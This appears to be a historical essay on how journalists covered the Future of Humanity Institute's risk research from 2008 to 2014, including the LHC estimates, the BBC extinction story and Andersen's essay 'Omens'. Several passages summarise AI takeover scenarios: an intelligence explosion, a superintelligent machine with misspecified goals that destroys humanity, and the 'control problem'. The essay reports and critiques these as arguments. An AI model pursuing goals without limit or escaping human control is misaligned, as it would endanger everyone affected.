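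The main weakness is the other one-in-a-thousand estimate, the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be. Something can be perfectly safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Bailey was unpersuaded because natural versions of such experiments have occurred trillions of times in the universe without visible harm, which is a good reason to keep the estimate low even if some of the theory is mistaken. He was less convincing when he also relied on Bostrom and Tegmark's one-in-a-trillion estimate, because Ord was questioning exactly that kind of calculation.

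Bailey's headline gave one in a thousand as the chance of the end of the world, when it was the chance of a flawed argument. Ord complained, and *Reason* added a correction that gave his estimate of the chance of disaster as between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Bailey also reported that Ord wanted the collider to stay off. The paper, published that October, is milder and calls for further analysis by a group that includes people from outside physics.

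British coverage followed in January 2009. Future of Humanity Institute (2009) records that a *Guardian* opinion piece of 24 January cited the work, but not whether the columnist agreed with it. *New Scientist* covered the paper four days later. The Kurzweil Library's summary of that report, *How do we know the LHC really is safe?* (2009), includes the formula and explains that the official figure holds only if the physicists' argument is correct.

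Kevin Hassett wrote *Atom Smasher Exposes Hole in Earth's Defenses* (Hassett, 2010) for *Businessweek* on 11 January 2010, when the collider was already starting to run. FHI's appearances list puts the article next to the *Guardian* piece, which suggests a date a year earlier. Hassett relied mainly on a review by the law professor Eric Johnson and brought in Ord as "one last concern". He gave Ord's estimate as between one in 1,000 and one in a million, so his upper figure was ten times the one in *Reason*'s correction. With 6.5 billion people at stake, that means 6.5 million expected deaths instead of 650,000.

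Hassett concluded that, if Ord's numbers were right, the collider was "the biggest policy error of all time", though he allowed that they might be wrong. He also called the cosmic-ray argument "a loser", because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly off into space while one made in the collider might stay put. As Ord and colleagues explain, a 2008 safety analysis by Giddings and Mangano had already answered this objection. It showed that dense stars would trap such black holes, and that any kind able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago. Hassett did not mention this analysis.

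### The BBC asks how humans will become extinct

Bloomberg Businessweek published another article about the end of the world, "Guardians of the Apocalypse", in December 2011. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) records only that the magazine interviewed Bostrom for an accompanying segment, "The End of the World as We Know It". This does not show that FHI featured in the main article, although Oxford's impact submission lists the article among Bostrom's significant media appearances.

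The most widely read report on FHI's risk work was Sean Coughlan's *How are humans going to become extinct?*, which BBC News published on 24 April 2013. Coughlan starts with dangers that people probably need not fear. Bostrom thinks humanity would probably survive pandemics and natural disasters, though they might kill enormous numbers of people. He calls the risk of extinction from asteroids and supervolcanoes within a century "extremely small". Nuclear war might also leave enough survivors for the species to continue.

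Coughlan only then turns to the dangers that are supposed to worry readers, introducing synthetic biology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence in that order. He doesn't explicitly rank them, but his order differs from that of the 2008 survey, in which AI and nanotechnology weapons tied for first place, above engineered pandemics. AI gets more space further down, where Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh compares it to stock-trading algorithms that can damage real economies. Daniel Dewey describes an "intelligence explosion", in which computers build ever more powerful computers and become harder to predict and control. The story has no killer robots, and Coughlan assures readers that the machines will not "suddenly develop a line in sarcasm and bad behaviour".

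The BBC story's reassurance about natural hazards accurately reflects Bostrom's argument that a species that has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years will probably survive another century of them. The story omits his endnote, which adds that this evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, for the same reason that the Earth's survival was poor evidence about colliders. It also includes pandemics in general among the survivable dangers, although the argument from past survival covers only natural pandemics.

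Coughlan distinguished mass death from extinction better than most reporters had in 2008, but he treated existential risk as extinction only. Bostrom has three further categories: humanity might stagnate permanently, develop advanced technology but use it terribly, or succeed and later be ruined. A nuclear war with survivors could count as existential if civilisation never recovered, though Bostrom adds that anyone who predicts this needs to explain why recovery would not happen. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, a jokier article on the same paper, lists all four categories.

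Both articles omit the paper's main argument, which is about the size of the future. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there will be at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. Bostrom warns that such reasoning raises unresolved problems about very small chances. Without this argument, readers knew that extinction was possible but not why he wanted to put preventing it ahead of nearly everything else.

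### Snowboarding and dung beetles

The BBC story included the line "Last year there were more academic papers published on snowboarding than human extinction." The comparison comes from a chart in Bostrom's 2013 paper in *Global Policy*, which shows the number of papers on various topics "listed in Scopus, August 2012". Scopus is a database of academic literature, and August 2012 is the date of the search. The caption doesn't limit the count to papers from one year, so "last year" seems to be the BBC's mistake. The Future of Humanity Institute reposted the sentence on its website without correcting it.

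The Popular Science writer found the comparison, which also included dung beetles, "a bit high-handed" and "amusingly wrong-headed". The writer argued that somebody will make any existing topic their life's work, and that Bostrom should leave "other legitimate avenues of research" alone.

Bostrom's complaint was that so few people study human extinction compared with a subject like dung beetles, not that research on dung beetles is illegitimate. He also did not want the study of extinction funded indiscriminately, because he feared the money would go to minor risks that are easy to study with familiar methods.

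Bostrom gives a stronger objection in one of his own endnotes, where he acknowledges that "a great deal of academic literature" deals with individual existential risks. A search for "human extinction" would miss a paper on asteroid impacts or nuclear winter that never uses the phrase. The chart is fair evidence that few scholars studied extinction as a subject in its own right, but it greatly understates the amount of research relevant to preventing it.

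### Oxford's case for impact

The University of Oxford cited this coverage in its submission to the national exercise that grades the research of British universities. It wrote that Bostrom had given many media interviews, "thereby contributing to the public awareness of the huge risks at stake". It reported that the BBC story had 1.2 million readers and over 13,000 shares on social media, and that an interview in *The Atlantic* had more than 6,000 shares. The BBC figures come from written testimony by the broadcaster's education correspondent, presumably Coughlan, who was well placed to know them but was also vouching for his own story.

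Such figures are decent evidence that FHI's ideas reached people far outside philosophy. They don't measure awareness well, because someone can click on an article without finishing, understanding or remembering it. To show a change in awareness, Oxford would have needed something like a survey of readers before and after, and the submission cites none. The £900,000 that the insurer Amlin contributed to a joint project with FHI on systemic risk is better evidence of influence, but Amlin paid after Bostrom had advised the company directly.

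## Ross Andersen's "Omens" and the coverage of artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) first appeared in coverage of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as one future technology among several, and Nick Bostrom wrote about it in much the same way. In June 2009 *Forbes* published his article on superintelligence in a special report on AI. The blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2009) counted over 20 contributors to the report, from "true believers" in superhuman machines to doubters such as the computer scientist David Gelernter.

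Another blog, *The AI Report* (2009), quoted a sentence from the *Forbes* series saying that superintelligence "would be the last invention biological man would ever need to make". The same sentence appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), his answer when the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. It begins with ways to make people cleverer, such as better infant nutrition, education, drugs and genetic engineering, before turning to machines. Bostrom did not think human-level AI was imminent, and said we cannot know whether it will take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. Once it arrived, he wrote, a machine able to improve its own design might reach superintelligence within weeks or even hours. He called it "an open question" whether the results would be good or bad. Readers in 2009 could easily have taken AI for a distant extension of human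 enhancement.

In October, *Forbes* (2009) grouped "robotic car builders, morally bound computer engineers and anti-aging scientists" together, called their vision of the future "a little horrifying at times", and linked to a picture gallery about the arrival of the transhumanists.

In May 2012 the British website of *Wired* ran "AI uprising: humans will be outsourced, not obliterated", which quoted Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, a Californian group that worked on AI safety. Armstrong shared the article on the forum LessWrong in *Short article on AI in UK online Wired*, and summarized its point as being that the danger lies in the other powers of intelligence, not in "shambling robots". A delighted reader called it probably the best press the Singularity Institute had ever had, partly because *Wired* presented the two men's assertions "without argument".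 The same reader found the headline a bit misleading, since the article soon moves from outsourcing to threats to humanity's existence. In another comment, a reader noted that the source *Wired* gave for a 50% estimate did not seem to support it.

### The *Atlantic* interview

Andersen (2012) interviewed Bostrom for *The Atlantic*, which published the interview on 6 March. Andersen's interview with Matthew Liao about human engineering appeared the same month. The Future of Humanity Institute lists the Bostrom interview under February, presumably because the two spoke then.

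The interview opens with the argument about how many people could one day exist, which the BBC left out a year later. Bostrom says that even a very small cut in the risk of losing those people tends to outweigh curing malaria or eliminating poverty. Andersen also let him explain the doomsday argument, which few general magazines would have printed. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that both totals seem equally likely at first. About 100 billion have lived so far. If you think of yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, your chance of being roughly the 100 billionth is a thousand times higher on the smaller total. The odds therefore shift from even to a thousand to one in favour of the smaller total, which means humanity would end much sooner. *The Atlantic* also printed Bostrom's caveat that he was "not at all sure" the argument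 is valid.

When Andersen asked which technology worried him most, Bostrom began with biotechnology and put AI "in the longer run". Andersen also asked about an estimate, from one of Bostrom's papers, that experts put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20%. Bostrom answered by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white and grey balls, but a black one would mean disaster, and nobody can put a ball back. The analogy shows why somemight worry, but it gives no way to determine whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Neither man identified the experts in the interview.

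AI mattered more to Bostrom than its place in that answer suggests. When Andersen asked whether he ranked civilisations by their energy use, Bostrom replied that a more relevant division would be between the time before machine superintelligence and the time after it. He also mentioned that FHI was working on the "control problem", or how to make sure a machine cleverer than people is safe.

Near the end, he complained that Hollywood usually shows AI risk as a robot army that "some muscular human hero" fights off with a machine gun. He blamed "good story bias". A film needs a protagonist and an evil enemy, and the humans have to win, so audiences see only the dangers that fit that plot. He concluded that people should think about existential risk in abstract terms, not through vivid scenarios.

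The popular technology site io9 recommended the interview in *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* but introduced Bostrom as famous for claiming that we all live in a computer simulation. In the interview, he says that the simulation argument doesn't tell us which of its three propositions is true.

### How "Omens" came about

Andersen spent a week with Bostrom in Oxford in December 2012. The online magazine *Aeon* published the resulting essay, *Omens*, on 25 February 2013. It is the longest and most ambitious piece of journalism about FHI from these years, and it devotes far more space to AI than the *Atlantic* interview did.

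Andersen explains the change through the book that became *Superintelligence*. He says Bostrom began assembling notes for it "early last year", meaning 2012. This date is almost certainly too late, since FHI was already handing out an early manuscript in January 2011.

### The argument of the essay

Andersen opens the essay with the story of Robert Plot, an Oxford professor who in 1676 received part of an enormous thigh bone from a local quarry and thought it came from a giant human. It came from a Megalosaurus, a dinosaur, and Andersen uses it to introduce the idea of extinction. He adds that 99% of all species that have lived on Earth are extinct, including more than five tool-using hominids.

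Bostrom is mostly not worried about natural threats. The Sun lies in a quiet part of the galaxy, and astronomers watch for asteroids. Humanity also survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano some 70,000 years ago, although the eruption left only a few thousand breeding pairs. Bostrom mentions a concern that survivors of a collapse might lack the easily accessible fuel needed to rebuild. Even if recovery took 100,000 years, he says, it would be "a brief pause on cosmic time scales".

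New technology worries Bostrom more than natural disasters do, because humanity has no record of surviving it. Andersen doubts that even a nuclear war would kill everybody. It would have to darken the sky long enough to destroy the world's crops. He points out that the Kuwaiti oil fires burned for ten months, yet little of their smoke reached the stratosphere. He then discusses engineered microbes, followed by AI.

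Most of the comments on AI in "Omens" come from Daniel Dewey, FHI's specialist in machine superintelligence and a former Google engineer. In his account, a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. A chess program pursues its goal ruthlessly, but it can act only on the board. A machine that acts in the physical world would need very carefully specified goals, because, Dewey says, "the strong realisation of most motivations is incompatible with human existence". Such a machine might tear up the Earth to build solar panels, with no more regard for people than builders have for an ant colony. Andersen adds that a kind goal might not help, since a machine told to maximise human happiness could conclude that the best method is to give people heroin. He also argues that even a machine that only answers questions might not be safe.

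Dewey's sentence is narrower than it sounds, because "strong realisation" means that the machine pursues its goal without limit, which would also require enormous power. On the question of power, Andersen relies on Armstrong, who says that a tiny difference in intelligence separates 7 billion humans from chimpanzees, an endangered species. The comparison is a good reason to take small advantages seriously, but it is poor evidence of what one machine could do quickly. Humans took many thousands of years to turn their advantage into control of the planet, and a great many people were involved.

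Andersen was cautious about timing, writing that human-level AI could be ten major insights away and that each might take an Einstein. He asked Dewey about the recent breakthrough in deep learning by Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto. Dewey thought the really impressive work was hidden in AI journals, and preferred to talk about a University of Alberta program that had learned to play a three-dimensional version of *Pac-Man* without being told the rules. Andersen had picked the better example, since today's leading AI systems use deep learning.

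The title refers to the essay's last big idea, about aliens. The consensus at FHI was that a civilisation with self-copying probes could settle the galaxy in less than a million years. Most planets in the galaxy are older than Earth, yet astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, infers that some barrier, which he calls the "great filter", stops dead matter from developing into a galaxy-wide civilisation. The filter may lie in our past, for example because life hardly ever starts, in which case humanity was lucky to get past it. If it lies in our future, something may stop nearly every civilisation that gets as far as ours.

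Bostrom therefore hoped that NASA's *Curiosity* rover would find no life on Mars. If life had begun separately on two planets in the same solar system, the origin of life could hardly be the barrier, and the barrier would more probably lie ahead. A vertebrate fossil would be worse news than a microbe, because it would rule out several possible early barriers.

The reasoning is sound, but a barrier in our future need not be extinction. Andersen suggests that travel between stars may be too difficult, or that advanced civilisations may prefer not to expand or may expand invisibly. A Martian fossil would make all of these possibilities more likely too, but Andersen no longer mentions them when he calls such a fossil "an omen".

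Toby Ord, who had pledged much of his income to fighting poverty, told Andersen he was not sure that existential risk was a bigger issue than poverty and had been splitting his efforts between the two. But he was finding it "increasingly plausible" that existential risk was the biggest moral issue in the world.

### Whose claims they are

Andersen usually makes clear who said what, but he also argues a good deal of FHI's case in his own voice. He tells readers that they must avoid anthropomorphising an AI if they want to understand the danger, and that a machine "wouldn't need to better the brain by much to be risky". He goes further on ethics, where he calls the counting of all our potential descendants a "proper accounting" of what would be lost through extinction, and so treats as settled a question that Ord was still struggling with.

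Andersen includes some reasons for doubt. He recalls that AI researchers in the 1950s made boasts that "still embarrass the field", and says nobody had come close to building a general AI. When he asked Dewey whether AI was the most severe near-term threat, Dewey said he was not sure and called it "a hypothesis we are holding lightly".

Still, everyone Andersen interviewed for the essay belonged to FHI, and no sceptic of AI risk appears in it, though sceptics were easy to find. Less than four weeks earlier, the AI researcher Dechter (2013) had responded in *Is AI scary?* to a *New York Times* article about AI risk by the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price: "I'm not remotely worried about this."

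Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, advised someone who was about to give a talk on AI risk on the objections to expect from a well-informed sceptic. The sceptic might ask why anyone should worry now, when people have been predicting human-level AI "soon" since the field began. They might also ask why anyone should listen to philosophers and mathematicians on this rather than to the people who build AI, and whether it would be better to build systems, test them and adapt than to lay down principles so far ahead of the technology. "Omens" touches on the first objection but not the other two.

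### Reception

The Future of Humanity Institute announced that the essay had been "very popular" and named two sites that had linked to it. One was the blog of Jason Kottke, who had recommended the *Atlantic* interview a week earlier in *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*. In *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, he called "Omens" "marvelous" and quoted at length the passage about a question-answering machine, which he described as "the most harrowing thing I've read in months". The part that impressed him most was therefore a vivid scenario from a colleague of Bostrom's, although Bostrom had told *The Atlantic* that such scenarios were the wrong way to think about the subject.

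The other site belonged to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. The foundation stressed the duty to future generations. It presented Andersen's lines about a "fire hose of future lives" as a paraphrase of Bostrom, but in the essay those lines are Andersen's own description of Ord's dilemma.

Quartz's *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct* turned the essay into a list "in increasing order of existential dread", ranking AI above nuclear weapons and biological warfare. It also attributed some of Dewey's words to Bostrom. io9's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid* said these thinkers considered AI "a much more deadly threat" than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war, and omitted Dewey's "holding lightly". Both sites included global warming among the lesser dangers, although "Omens" never discusses it.

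In Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013), Paul Gilster, who writes about interstellar flight, praised "Omens" as "elegant and illuminating" but set AI aside to focus on the great filter. He took the essay as an argument for a strong space programme and colonies on other worlds, though Bostrom had told *The Atlantic* that a well-stocked bunker on Earth would be much cheaper and easier than a space colony.

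"Omens" seems to have drawn no substantial published criticism. The objections came from readers, mainly in the 2013 thread *Is artificial intelligence more a threat to humanity than an asteroid?* on the discussion site MetaFilter. One reader dismissed the AI section as "a tired SF cliche masquerading as deep philosophical insight". Several thought resource depletion and other concrete threats should come first, and one doubted that a machine as clever as a person could run without using vastly more power than a brain.

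In the most thoughtful comment, a reader argued that "Omens" skips the intermediate steps. The reader expected people to live with machines that only model processes, and with general intelligences less clever than themselves, and to learn from both before anyone builds an all-knowing oracle. Andersen doesn't answer this argument, which is a reason to expect some warning, though people could still fail to act on it.

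Coverage of FHI and AI increased after that. The BBC's extinction story that April gave AI a good deal of space. Early in 2014, according to FHI's page *Daniel Dewey interviewed on existential risk*, Armstrong publicly welcomed Google's decision to set up an AI ethics board after it bought DeepMind. In March The Next Web (2014) interviewed Armstrong and reported that people who watch technology were starting to take the threat from AI seriously. It called the threat a "Terminator-style scenario", the same picture Bostrom had complained about two years earlier.

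### "Safe hands"

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in online comments in 2014 that FHI had spent the previous couple of years building a list of "safe hands" journalists, and that its publicity had become better and more consistent as a result. His example of good coverage was Andersen's work for *Aeon* and *The Atlantic*, which he credited to Andersen being a sophisticated reporter who needed little explained to him.

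He was writing just after *The Guardian* had disappointed him with a light-hearted article about FHI's sister centre in Cambridge. He had supplied some catastrophic scenarios for the article. His text on geoengineering had said that scientific consensus was against using it without in-depth study, and he had asked the reporter to make clear that the scenarios were worst cases worth studying, not likely events. He said most of this was left out. The article made a toy example from research papers, about a machine with a trivial goal, look like a literal prediction of doom.

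He concluded that editors often see qualifiers as verbosity, and that a reasonable claim can become very unreasonable without them. What happened to Dewey's caveat at io9 supports this. But he also reported that a couple of friends who were new to the subject got a better impression from the *Guardian* article than he had expected, so experts may overestimate the damage.

Choosing reporters in this way makes coverage less independent. FHI was judging the quality of its own coverage, and a journalist who gets a week of access because the institute trusts him has some reason to keep that trust. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues were even considering accepting only media opportunities that let them write the material themselves or edit it before publication. Nothing suggests that Andersen held back a criticism, and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not say whether Andersen was on the list. Ronald Bailey, whose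 travel FHI had paid for in 2008, got a headline badly wrong, but he did report that a CERN physicist objected furiously to Ord's argument, whereas "Omens" includes nobody objecting to Dewey's.
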